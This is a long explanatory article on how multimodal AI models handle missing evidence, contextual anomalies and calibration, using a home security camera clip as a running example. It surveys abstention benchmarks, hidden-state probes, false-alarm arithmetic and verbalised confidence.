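These figures come from the first version of the benchmark. A later review discarded 24 of its 226 wall pairs, corrected another 22 and made the questions about unpredictable motion more precise. On the corrected videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained 17% of the time, up from 7%, although changes to the model in the meantime may explain part of the rise. The true gap is probably smaller than the original ratios suggest.

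The gap also depends on how strange the question is. Asking for the weight of a colour is nonsense whatever the video shows. In the wall scenes, the altered questions asked for details that even the unobstructed video did not reveal, and the same model abstained on 17% of them, compared with 11% of the questions about hidden outcomes. Models seem to abstain more often when the wording shows that a question can't be answered, and a camera company's question about whether anything abnormal is happening gives no such clue.

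Models also abstain more often when something visibly blocks the view. In the first version of the benchmark, they abstained 41% of the time when asked which of two balls racing through a tunnel came out first, but never when asked whether a block would slide off. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tested three leading models on 2,079 questions, reports a similar pattern. The models abstained when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to make sense of it when it was degraded or contradictory. The back-door clip gives no visible sign that evidence is absent.

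When models failed to abstain, they usually invented evidence. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 such failures from each of six models and found that between 87% and 99% contained an observation that was not in the video. In one case, a wall hid an object's entire motion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right at one second, hitting the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. Such detail would make a home-camera alert look better supported than a bare "normal", even though it may not be.

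Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of voids with reasoning on and 34% with it off. The large Qwen3-VL model abstained less often in its reasoning version (29%) than in its ordinary one (38%). Cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget changed almost nothing.

In 24% of the sampled failures of Qwen3-VL's reasoning version, the reasoning text included doubts about the evidence, but the final answer left them out. Pramono and colleagues suggest that training may reward fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation. They did not test this, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that common grading schemes reward guessing.

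Simulation makes it certain which questions have answers, but the scenes are less realistic, with only rigid objects and no people, cloth or water. Pramono and colleagues consider them easier than real footage, so home-camera clips could produce worse results. On the other hand, the standard prompt tells the model that it is part of a robot and must provide a final answer, which may discourage abstention more than an ordinary question would. The sixteen models are also no longer the newest. The scoring only distinguishes answering from abstaining, so it gives no credit for a reply that includes a confidence estimate, such as "probably left, 60%".

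### A signal that does not reach the answer

The success of the guided prompt suggests that models carry information about missing evidence that their ordinary answers do not reflect. Pramono and colleagues looked for this information by training linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. Hidden states are the vectors that each layer passes to the next, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, using learned weights. Here, the sum scores how likely a case is to be a void, and AUROC measures how well that score ranks voids above controls.

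A probe trained and tested on the same set of cases scores a perfect 1 from the first layer. That proves little, because a video with a wall in it looks different from one without. The team therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. The best result, 0.91, came from a probe trained on hidden outcomes in the wall scenes and tested on spotting nonsensical questions about other scenes. The videos in each test pair were identical, so differences in appearance can't explain that result.

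The other eleven combinations ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. All twelve figures are somewhat inflated, because the team reported the best-performing of the 37 layers for each combination.

The probes worked almost as well on only the voids that the model had answered instead of abstaining, with their score falling from 0.91 to 0.87. The information was therefore present even when the model's answer did not reflect it. Probes on Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B gave broadly similar results.

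A probe can still pick up information that has no influence on the output. Pramono and colleagues checked for influence by steering, which means altering the hidden states while the model runs. They subtracted the average hidden state on controls from the average on voids and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction v, and they added a multiple of it at layer 20:

h ← h + αv

With the guided prompt and α set to 10, adding v raised abstention on answerable cases from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it cut abstention on voids from 67% to 32%. The direction can therefore cause or suppress abstention, but this does not prove that the model uses it when abstaining without steering. The direction could also partly represent a general tendency to hedge.

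With the standard prompt, adding v raised Qwen's abstention on controls only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the prompt blocks the signal from reaching the answer. The block was partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it is not a general feature of these models.

Steering changes how often a model abstains, but it doesn't make the model better at selecting which questions to abstain on. In this experiment, it worked by making Qwen refuse questions that had answers. The probe is more useful for estimating confidence, but it requires access to the hidden states.

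Models show the same gap between what they can detect and what they do when the images are real photographs. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) collected 1,852 questions about unedited photos, half of them unanswerable. They filtered out questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable, because on one earlier benchmark a probe given only the text could predict this 90% of the time. When simply asked the questions, eight open-weight models declined to answer 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether each question was answerable, the open-weight models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%.

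Asking for a judgement brought out a real ability, but it also made the models too strict. The open models now rejected 23% of the answerable questions and the closed ones 32%.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen found a direction in the hidden states that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the model was answering directly. They then trained the model to begin each response with a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable". The share of questions on which it correctly chose between answering and abstaining rose from 57% to 86%. On a benchmark it had not trained on, the model still made many errors. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53%, about the same as that of the much larger GPT-4o.

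Models may not have a single "not enough evidence" signal to train on or amplify. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction from the wall scenes raised abstention on answerable scenes of unpredictable motion from 18% to 90%, but the direction from the unpredictable scenes raised abstention on wall scenes only from 0% to 2%.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, reached a similar conclusion using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary. They strengthened features associated with abstaining and weakened those associated with answering. In LLaVA-1.6, this helped most when the image or the answer options did not fit the question, and less when the options only lacked the right answer.

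### Telling a bad picture from a bad question

A camera company would want to know the source of a model's uncertainty as well as its size. Cleaning a dirty lens or rewording a vague question can help, but not when the clip and the question are already clear and details about the household are missing.

Wang and colleagues tested whether existing uncertainty scores respond to each source of doubt. They used photos and questions that blind people had submitted to the VizWiz project, along with annotators' reasons why people might answer differently. They selected 150 clean photo-question pairs, 150 with poor photos, 150 with invalid or subjective questions, and 122 in which the photo did not settle the question. One of the strongest scores was semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. The table gives its AUROC for telling each kind of doubtful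 pair from the clean ones.

| Model | Poor photo | Bad question | Photo does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On eight of the nine models tested, semantic entropy was worst at detecting that the photo did not settle the question. *Grounded or Guessing?* proposes a trained probe, which did even worse at this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe scored 0.90 for poor photos and 0.89 for bad questions, but only 0.54, close to chance, for questions the photo did not settle. Of the 122 photo-question pairs in that last group, 113 contained an ambiguous reference and only nine lacked the necessary evidence, so the benchmark has very few cases like the back-door clip.

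None of these results shows that a score can distinguish a bad photo from a bad question. The benchmark compares each group only with clean pairs, and a single number that rises for both can't indicate which one is the problem.

Answer length also explains part of the apparent success. On Gemma 4 12B, word count separated poor photos from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, beating semantic entropy. Gemma refused to answer about 71% of the poor photos and 3% of the clean ones, and refusals tend to be longer than answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on repeated answers fell to 0.67 on Gemma and 0.51 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For those models, much of what the scores detected was already clear from the text of the reply. InternVL3.5-8B refused only 8% of the poor photos, and length did not help distinguish them from clean ones.

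The uncertainty scores tracked new mistakes poorly. When Wang and colleagues added noise to simple computer-generated scenes or typing errors to the questions, some right answers became wrong. The change in uncertainty identified those cases with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

Repeated answers are least informative when something irrelevant in the picture misleads the model every time. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, give the example of a model that kept answering "Japanese dish", probably because of Japanese writing in the background. Its answers agreed, so semantic entropy was low. Their method uses an object detector to find the things that the question is about, crops the image to a box around them and asks the question again. It then compares the two spreads of answers, a measure they call semantic divergence:

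D = Σₛ P(s | v′) × ln[P(s | v′) / P(s | v)]

Here v is the full image, v′ is the crop and s is a group of answers with the same meaning. Suppose the model answers "normal" 90% of the time for a full frame from the back-door camera and 50% of the time for a crop of the adult and the door. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If the answers split evenly for both images, the divergence is 0, even though the model is about as uncertain as it can be.

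The measure is zero here by design. Ambiguity in the relevant part of the image should affect both versions alike, so the measure excludes it and captures only the model's reliance on the background, which Luo and colleagues count as epistemic uncertainty. Their proof assumes that the background and the relevant evidence contribute separately to the model's scores, and that the crop preserves all the relevant evidence.

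On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photos, the method detected InternVL2-8B's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.813, against 0.787 for semantic entropy alone. The method blends the two measures, with a weight of 0.95 on semantic entropy and 0.05 on the new measure. A test of the new measure by itself gives better evidence for the idea. On VQAv2 and a harder set, cropping to the relevant objects beat cropping at random by 6.5 to 14 percentage points of AUROC. But on one test of whether objects were present, the blend scored 0.66 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while a rival method scored 0.81.

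The measure captures only one kind of epistemic uncertainty. If the model mistakes the crowbar for an umbrella in both the full frame and the crop, the divergence is zero. The method also treats everything outside the box as a distraction, which is a problem for contextual anomalies. A suitcase on the step or a smashed window beside the door may decide whether the scene is normal, and if the crop removes it, the model's answer should change.

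## Why is "anomalous here, normal elsewhere" hard to judge and costly to get wrong?

A model that examines the whole frame can use visible evidence, such as a smashed window beside the back door. But the frame usually contains no evidence of whether anyone in the house works nights, which can make the same clip routine in one home and alarming in another.

Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, define contextual anomalies with conditional probability. An observation x is anomalous in a context c if it is unlikely under p(x | c), the distribution of what normally happens in that context. Most anomaly detectors instead learn the marginal distribution, p(x), which pools all the contexts:

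p(x) = Σ p(x | c) × p(c), summed over all contexts c

### Rare overall or rare in one home

Suppose half of a camera company's customers live with a shift worker and half do not. In the shift-worker homes, somebody opens the back door at about 2 a.m. on 10% of nights. In the other homes this happens on 0.1% of nights, or roughly once in three years. Across all the homes, the probability is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505

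If the company flags every event with a probability below 0.01, it will never flag a 2 a.m. door opening, even in homes where one is very unusual. Raising the cut-off to 0.06 is worse, because the software then flags the door in every home and 99% of the alerts go to shift workers' families. The original cut-off works if the software uses p(x | c), which is 0.001 in the homes where the opening is unusual and 0.10 in shift workers' homes.

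The marginal distribution can also make a routine event look rare. If only one home in 200 had a shift worker, the overall probability of an opening would be about 0.0015. The software would flag every opening, and each shift worker's family would get a needless alert about every ten nights.

AUROC has the same problem, even though it needs no cut-off. Wilkinghoff and colleagues point out that it still relies on one ranking of events holding in every context. Here the door gets the same score in both kinds of home, so no ranking based on that score can separate the anomalous case from the normal one.

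An event with a low p(x | c) is also not necessarily dangerous. In the homes without a shift worker, most 2 a.m. door openings may be by residents who can't sleep. In a shift worker's home, a burglar who arrives at 2 a.m. may look ordinary if the software records only that the door opened. A low p(x | c) is a reason to look more closely, but how useful the probability is depends on how much detail x contains.

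### Working out which context holds

In practice, the software does not receive the value of c. Wilkinghoff and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that records a person in a museum gallery. At night, a guard on patrol is normal, but an unknown person is an anomaly. During opening hours, kneeling is normal for a visitor but suspicious for a member of staff.

They distinguish three kinds of context:

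- Environmental context covers outside conditions and whatever follows from them. The time and the museum's opening hours together determine whether it is open.
- Modal context is evidence about the situation carried by one of the available signals. In the museum, the person's appearance gives uncertain evidence of who they are.
- Latent context is something no sensor records. Whether the person has permission to be there is latent, and a system has to infer it from their identity, the hours and the museum's rules.

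The software could avoid this inference by scoring the event under every context and keeping either the highest or the lowest probability. But it would then treat the back door opening as normal in every home if it kept the highest (0.10), or as an anomaly in every home if it kept the lowest (0.001).

Guessing the context from the event itself is hardly better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a home has a shift worker, given a 2 a.m. opening, is

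(0.5 × 0.10) / 0.0505 ≈ 99%

Software that reasons this way would call every opening normal. It would be right about the context 99 times out of 100, and wrong every time the door opened in a home where that hardly ever happens. It needs separate evidence of the context, such as several weeks of records from the same door. Wilkinghoff and colleagues give a medical example: a fast heartbeat is normal during exercise but worrying at rest, and a motion sensor can show whether the person is exercising.

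They also address the objection that models trained on several kinds of data at once already pick up context. They reply that such training rewards good prediction or reconstruction, and does nothing to separate the conditions from the behaviour to be judged. Another objection is that treating context separately adds complexity and requires data from every setting. They reply that operators of simpler systems already take on this burden when they adjust thresholds by hand and retrain for each site.

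The remaining objection is that a large enough model will learn context by itself. They reply that a better estimate of p(x) is still an estimate of p(x). The door example supports them, because an overall probability of 0.0505 could come from two halves of the homes with very different rates, or from homes that all open the door on 5.05% of nights. More footage would make the overall estimate more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish these cases unless somebody recorded which home the footage came from.

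*Out of Context* is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its reply about size also applies better to detectors trained only on normal footage than to multimodal language models, which compute the probability of an answer given a clip and a prompt. The prompt can include context such as "the owner works nights". The paper also concedes that some events, such as those that break physical or safety limits, may be anomalous everywhere, and that the simpler marginal approach is preferable for them.

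### Three doubts about one clip

For the back-door clip, it helps to separate doubt about what happened, doubt about the context and doubt about the rule that applies.

| Doubt about | Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Did the adult use a key or force the lock? | A sharper picture or a better model |
| The context | Does the adult live there? Does anyone work nights? | Facts about the household |
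| The rule | Does this family want an alert when their teenage son comes home at 2 a.m.? | The family's instructions |

The rule for what counts as anomalous can remain in doubt even when everything else is clear. Two families could each see a son come in through the same kind of door, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether it was anomalous. The family would have to state its wishes or the system would have to ask, because neither a better camera nor face recognition would reveal them.

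### An error rate that a larger model cannot reduce

Suppose 100 homes produce identical clips, the software sends the same prompt with each, and 30 of the families would call the event anomalous. A model that answers "normal" every time is wrong 30% of the time. If it answers "normal" with probability q and "anomalous" otherwise, its expected error rate is

0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

This is lowest when q is 1, so no model can do better than 30%, whatever its size or training. The ideal confidence in "normal" is 70% for all 100 homes, so it can't help find the 30 where "normal" is wrong.

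Extra information can lower the limit, though perhaps not to zero. Say 50 of the homes have a shift worker, and only two of those families would call the event anomalous, compared with 28 of the other 50. A model given this information should answer "normal" for homes with a shift worker and "anomalous" for the rest. It would be wrong in 2 + 22 = 24 homes. The remaining errors come from other differences between the homes, including what the families want.

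Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, prove a similar limit for a model's internal representation. If an encoder turns two images that need opposite labels into the same vector, no classifier that works only from that vector can label both correctly, because a function can't give two outputs for one input. This limit matters in practice only if encoders produce such collisions.

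Their example is a runner, who is normal on a track and anomalous on a motorway. The picture shows the context, but an encoder trained mainly to recognise subjects may discard it. On 1,026 real photographs of this type, CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, separated anomalous from normal scenes with an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The team's own model, which encodes the subject and the surroundings separately, reached 0.80 after training on about 23,000 synthetic images. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal language model with no training on the task, reached 0.73, so ordinary models do retain some of the contextual information.

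The runner is a case of epistemic uncertainty because a better encoder can recover the motorway. Improving the encoder doesn't help when the missing context is a work schedule that was never in the input.

### The 91 clips that people could not settle

SmartHome-Bench contains 91 "vague abnormal" clips, 7.6% of the total, on which its annotators could not agree. Zhao and colleagues sensibly hid the original YouTube titles from the annotators so that the labels would depend on the footage, though a title might have resolved some of the disagreements. The team created no "vague normal" label, so all 91 counted as anomalies.

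A model's accuracy on these clips is therefore the share that it flags, and a model that called everything abnormal would score 100%. This share varied greatly with the prompting method. GPT-4o mini flagged 34% of the 91 clips when the prompt contained the benchmark's full list of normal and abnormal events. It flagged 81% with a three-step method in which a model condenses the list to ten rules, makes a prediction and then checks it against the rules. The same change took GPT-4o from 23% to 51%. Since the annotators had no agreed answer, the higher figures show only that the models flagged more clips.

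*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a benchmark for driving scenes, by contrast labels ambiguous frames normal. This choice can change which model scores highest. With SmartHome-Bench's simplest prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 70.8% accuracy, ahead of GPT-4o mini (69.9%) and GPT-4o (68.4%). If the 91 clips had counted as normal, Claude would have scored 68.2% and come third, behind GPT-4o mini (69.5%) and GPT-4o (68.8%).

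None of the prompts contained information about the household. The longer ones included a warning that people in a video might or might not be the camera's owners. In the benchmark's list of events, routine activity by homeowners and known visitors is normal, and trespassing is abnormal. Applying that distinction requires knowing who lives in the home.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dog engaging with a person, which is normal if the person is its owner and an anomaly if the dog is trying to drive off an intruder. They suggest recognising familiar faces and letting users customise the list of anomalies.

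Even when annotators agreed on a clip, they were applying the same general rules, and a particular family may have different ones. In one such clip, a cat is outside alone. A model first called this normal, then changed its answer after checking a rule about pets outdoors without their owner, and the paper presents the change as a correction. But many households let their cats out every day, and for them the first answer was right.

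### Benchmarks that supply more of the context

Some newer benchmarks show the facts that decide whether an event is anomalous. *CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has 2,950 videos covering 18 kinds of event that are always anomalous, such as vandalism, and 14 that are anomalous only in some circumstances. Climbing a cliff, for example, is anomalous only without safety gear, and crossing a road is normal on a zebra crossing with a green light.

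One task was to mark the periods in each video that showed an anomaly. The best of ten general models reached an average overlap of 23% between the marked and true periods. A model that the team trained on the benchmark's own training videos reached 35%. These results combine both kinds of event, so they do not isolate the effect of context, and the models are now old. However, the results suggest that models can do badly even when the necessary evidence is visible.

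Whether an event is anomalous may also depend on the history of the place where it happens. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fight, which is normal inside a boxing ring and an anomaly in the audience. The paper also distinguishes context from location. People may walk on the grass in one corner of a scene and never in another. Recognising grass would not help a detector tell the two corners apart, so it would have to watch that scene for a while.

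The team surveyed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from major conferences in 2024 and 2025. None modelled what is normal at each location, and 16 relied on a language model's built-in notion of normality. The team then tested several detectors on StreetScene, footage of a single street with anomalies such as jaywalking and illegal parking. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking anomalous frames above normal ones.

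| Detector | What it learned from | UCF-Crime (many scenes) | StreetScene (one street) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | Pretrained models only | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | Pretrained models only | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | Pretrained models only | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal video of the street | – | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal video of the street | – | 0.67 |

The detectors that relied on general knowledge did well on crimes but scored close to chance on the street. Context may not explain the whole drop, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. The comparison within StreetScene is better evidence, and there the detectors that had seen the street's normal traffic did clearly better. But 0.67 is still a modest score, probably too low to satisfy a shift worker's family.

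*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) seems closest to the household case, although it uses text logs from smart-home devices instead of video. It gave models a log of timestamped changes, such as a lock opening, and a short household profile, such as "night shift worker". Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected anomalies with 57.8% accuracy in this task, compared with 66.1% when it judged a single snapshot of 62 devices without a profile.

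However, the "context-dependent" anomalies are mainly ones that unfold over time, such as a kitchen tap left running. The logs contain up to 4,732 changes, so the lower score may be due to their length. Still, adding a profile to the prompt did not make the task easy.

In driving, part of the context comes from the car itself. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) applies the anomaly label to a scene and the car's action together. Hard braking is right when a child runs into the road but wrong on an empty motorway. A model infers the required action from footage that doesn't show what the car did next, and the system compares that action with the car's recorded motion. A home camera has no equivalent record of what should happen at the back door.

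### Models may ignore the rule they receive

The simplest way to resolve doubt about the rule is to write it in the prompt. This only works if the model's judgement changes when the rule does. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) calls a model's failure to adjust its judgement "definition blindness" and shows that standard tests can miss it.

LaGoVAD is a detector that takes a written definition of what counts as an anomaly. On the XD-Violence benchmark, it scored an AUROC of 0.859 in a test that varies the definition. A part of the detector that never receives the definition scored 0.847. Normal frames made up 88% of the frames the detector was supposed to rank low, so it could do well by spotting anything dramatic.

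Song and Lee therefore left out the normal frames and measured how often the event named in the definition ranked above other anomalies. If the definition was "explosion", for example, explosions should have ranked above shootings. LaGoVAD scored 0.41 on XD-Violence, below chance. Two general multimodal language models, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3 8B, scored 0.67 and 0.71. A method that scores each definition relative to competing ones, and removes the evidence they share, scored 0.87.

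The general models did worse on 43 natural videos that each contained at least two kinds of anomaly. The team tested how well the models detected a target event when given its definition, compared with when given definitions of the other events in the same video. The matching definition should have raised the AUROC, but it lowered the score by 6 points for Qwen3-VL and 3 points for InternVL3. The sample is small, and larger models than these may follow definitions better. But "explosion" is also an easier rule to follow than "alert me unless it's my son, and on school nights alert me even then".

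### Most alerts can be false even with a good detector

Real incidents are rare, which makes false alarms expensive. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a real incident, and a detector catches 90% of the incidents and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other clips. Out of 100,000 clips, 100 show an incident and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 99,900, which is 4,995 clips. The share of alerts that are real is

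90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

When an owner gets an alert from this detector, there is about a 98% chance that nothing is wrong. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

SmartHome-Bench shows roughly how far the tested models were from that. Its most accurate single-model set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the three-step method, caught 82% of the abnormal clips. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 25% of the normal ones. At those rates, if one clip in 1,000 showed an incident, about one alert in 300 would be real. Newer models may do much better, and ordinary footage probably contains more empty driveways and fewer puzzling scenes than a benchmark that is about half abnormal. But even if the false-alarm rate were fifty times lower, most alerts would still be false.

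Whether such a detector is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless alert and 5 for a missed intruder, a system that never sends an alert incurs a total penalty of 5 per 1,000 clips. The detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms incurs about 50 for needless alerts and, on average, another 0.5 for missed intruders, which is ten times as much. It only becomes worthwhile if missing an intruder is worse than sending about 55 needless alerts. Many owners would accept that many alerts to avoid missing a burglar, but hardly any would to avoid missing a raccoon.

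The average also doesn't show which homes get the false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% over all homes could mean 50% in the tenth of homes with unusual routines and none in the rest. If a camera in one of those homes records 20 normal clips a day, the family gets about ten false alerts daily. They will probably switch the alerts off, which reduces the detection rate in their home to zero.

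## Can a model be asked how sure it is?

The simplest way to spare shift workers' families some of those false alerts would be to ask the model for a confidence rating and hold back alerts with low ratings. For the back-door clip, the camera company could add a line to the prompt asking for a confidence between 0 and 100%. Researchers call the number the model writes its verbalised confidence. The company could instead use an abstention prompt, which tells the model to reply "I don't know" when it can't judge the clip.

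In P(true), a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, the model first gives an answer, such as "normal". The software then shows it the clip again with that answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(true) is 0.60/0.75 = 80%.

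| Way of asking | Result | What it needs | Extra cost per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A confidence from 0 to 100% | Text output | A few tokens |
| Allowed "I don't know" | An answer or an abstention | Text output | One line in the prompt |
| P(true) | A probability | Token probabilities | A second pass over the clip |

If the provider hides the token probabilities, the company can still estimate P(true) by asking the true-or-false question 20 times and counting the "true" responses, but it pays for 20 more passes. In either case the model is judging its own answer, so if it mistook the crowbar for an umbrella the first time, it will probably do so again.

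A model can easily state how sure it is, because the number is ordinary text. It produces "90%" one token at a time, just as it produces "normal", and nothing in its design ties the number to the probability of the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns against treating stated confidence, token probabilities and behaviour such as hedging or refusing as interchangeable. A model could write "95% sure" after an answer whose token had a probability of 51%.

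Asking models to state their confidence as a number has become popular. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces this to a 2023 finding that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later work found that the stated numbers were also too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express certainty. Better prompt wording doesn't reliably fix this, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

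### Ninety-five per cent sure of nearly everything

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name what was in a picture, such as a bird species or a make of bag. The benchmark has 3,500 picture-question pairs, and answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. To measure calibration, it also asked each model to give its best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

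| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.440 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 0.379 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 0.423 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Instruct) | 23.5% | 0.690 | 0.25 |

The accuracies come from a separate run in which the models were not asked for their confidence, and they exclude questions about famous people, which the closed models often refused to answer. The slope shows how much accuracy rises with stated confidence, and would be 1 for a perfectly calibrated model. A slope of 0.54 means that accuracy rises by about five points for every ten-point rise in stated confidence.

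Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 85% of the questions. Even if all its right answers were among these, at most about 56% of them could have been right (0.474/0.85). The confidence scores carry some information, since the slope is well above zero, but a threshold on them can do little to separate right from wrong among the 85% of answers bunched at the top of the scale.

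GPT-5.1 has about the same calibration error as Gemini 3 Pro, but its accuracy and ECE together imply a lower average confidence, roughly 67% compared with over 90% for Gemini. It was the only model that made substantial use of the low end of the scale, and it was overconfident mainly because it recognised so little.

These errors may be somewhat overstated, because Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that all five of their screening models got right and thinned out the other easy ones. Removing questions that models get right makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 90 are right, removing half of the right ones leaves 45 right out of 55, or 82%. The team also works for Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, the model with the lowest calibration error. Even so, a model that gives 95% confidence almost everywhere is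 probably not distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that training data contain too few examples of uncertainty and that post-training favours assertiveness, but they did not test either explanation. They chose pictures that contain enough information to answer the question, so these errors come from gaps in the models' knowledge. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that stated confidence also does not fall far enough when images are corrupted.

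### Radiologists against sixteen models

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tested newer models with a scoring system that penalises overconfidence. For each of 200 cases, 16 models and a panel of radiologists gave either a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

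The maximum works out to 10 points per case, so a reader who answered every case at full confidence would need to be right 69% of the time to score 758 and 75% of the time to match the radiologists.

Gemini 3 Pro got the most diagnoses right of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 scored higher once confidence was counted. The lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. At full confidence, the break-even point is again a 50% chance of being right, so these models must have given many confident answers that were wrong more often than right. The problem was worst among open-weight models and models trained specially for medicine, which attempted nearly every case.

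Diagnostic accuracy has risen quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy on the 50 cases in the first version of RadLE. GPT-5 scored 30%, and Gemini 3 Pro, released months later, scored 51%. Trainees scored 45% and radiologists 83%. These figures don't include confidence, so they can't show whether the models' judgement of their own answers improved as quickly.

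RadLE's penalty discourages blind guessing, but it may not reward honest reports of confidence. If the points at lower confidence levels shrink in proportion, a reader with a 70% chance of being right does best by claiming the highest level. To score well, the reader then needs to know only whether the chance of being right is above or below 50%.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

An abstention prompt gives a model the option of declining to answer, without asking for a numerical confidence. On TRAPSBench, one such prompt greatly increased the share of unanswerable videos on which models abstained. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that abstention prompts nearly solve the problem for ordinary photographs but fail for images of galaxies.

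The 2025 version of the paper, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, describes experiments in which six models, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Qwen, sorted photos into ten everyday categories such as cats and cars. Wang and Nalisnick added increasing amounts of noise to 1,000 photos. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy fell as the noise grew. When the prompt also told the models to return "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous to classify, they rejected more images as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher.

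The models also did well when a photo belonged to none of the ten categories. The largest Qwen model rejected 98.6% of the 1,200 such photos, and nearly all of its rejections were correct.

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, were harder. The models had to label 1,000 real ECGs normal or abnormal and return "unknown" for 500 pictures of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected all 500 pictures, but its precision of 0.36 means that it also rejected about 890 of the real ECGs, which Wang and Nalisnick call over-rejection. The prompt also allowed "unknown" for a signal the model couldn't classify, so these answers may have reflected real uncertainty, but they would be of little use to a cardiologist.

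The galaxy test used 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. How much the volunteers disagree about an image indicates how ambiguous it is. The models became less accurate as disagreement rose, but letting them answer "unknown" improved accuracy only marginally.

To find out why, Wang and Nalisnick had the models write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed. The captions varied more for noisy photos, especially those the models rejected. For galaxies, they varied by about the same amount regardless of how much the volunteers disagreed, so the models seem not to have detected the ambiguity. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of knowledge about galaxies, which is plausible, although they didn't test a model that had that knowledge. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have more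 knowledge of astronomy.

### A family's habits are more like galaxies than like noise

Any model that has seen enough photographs can recognise noise, but it has to know what separates one type of galaxy from another to notice that a galaxy is ambiguous. Judging household clips also requires specific knowledge. A clip of a cat alone in the garden looks clear, and it is ambiguous only to someone who knows that some families let their cats out and others don't. If the model has learned a general rule that a pet outside without its owner is abnormal, allowing it to abstain is unlikely to help, because it can already classify the clip using that rule.

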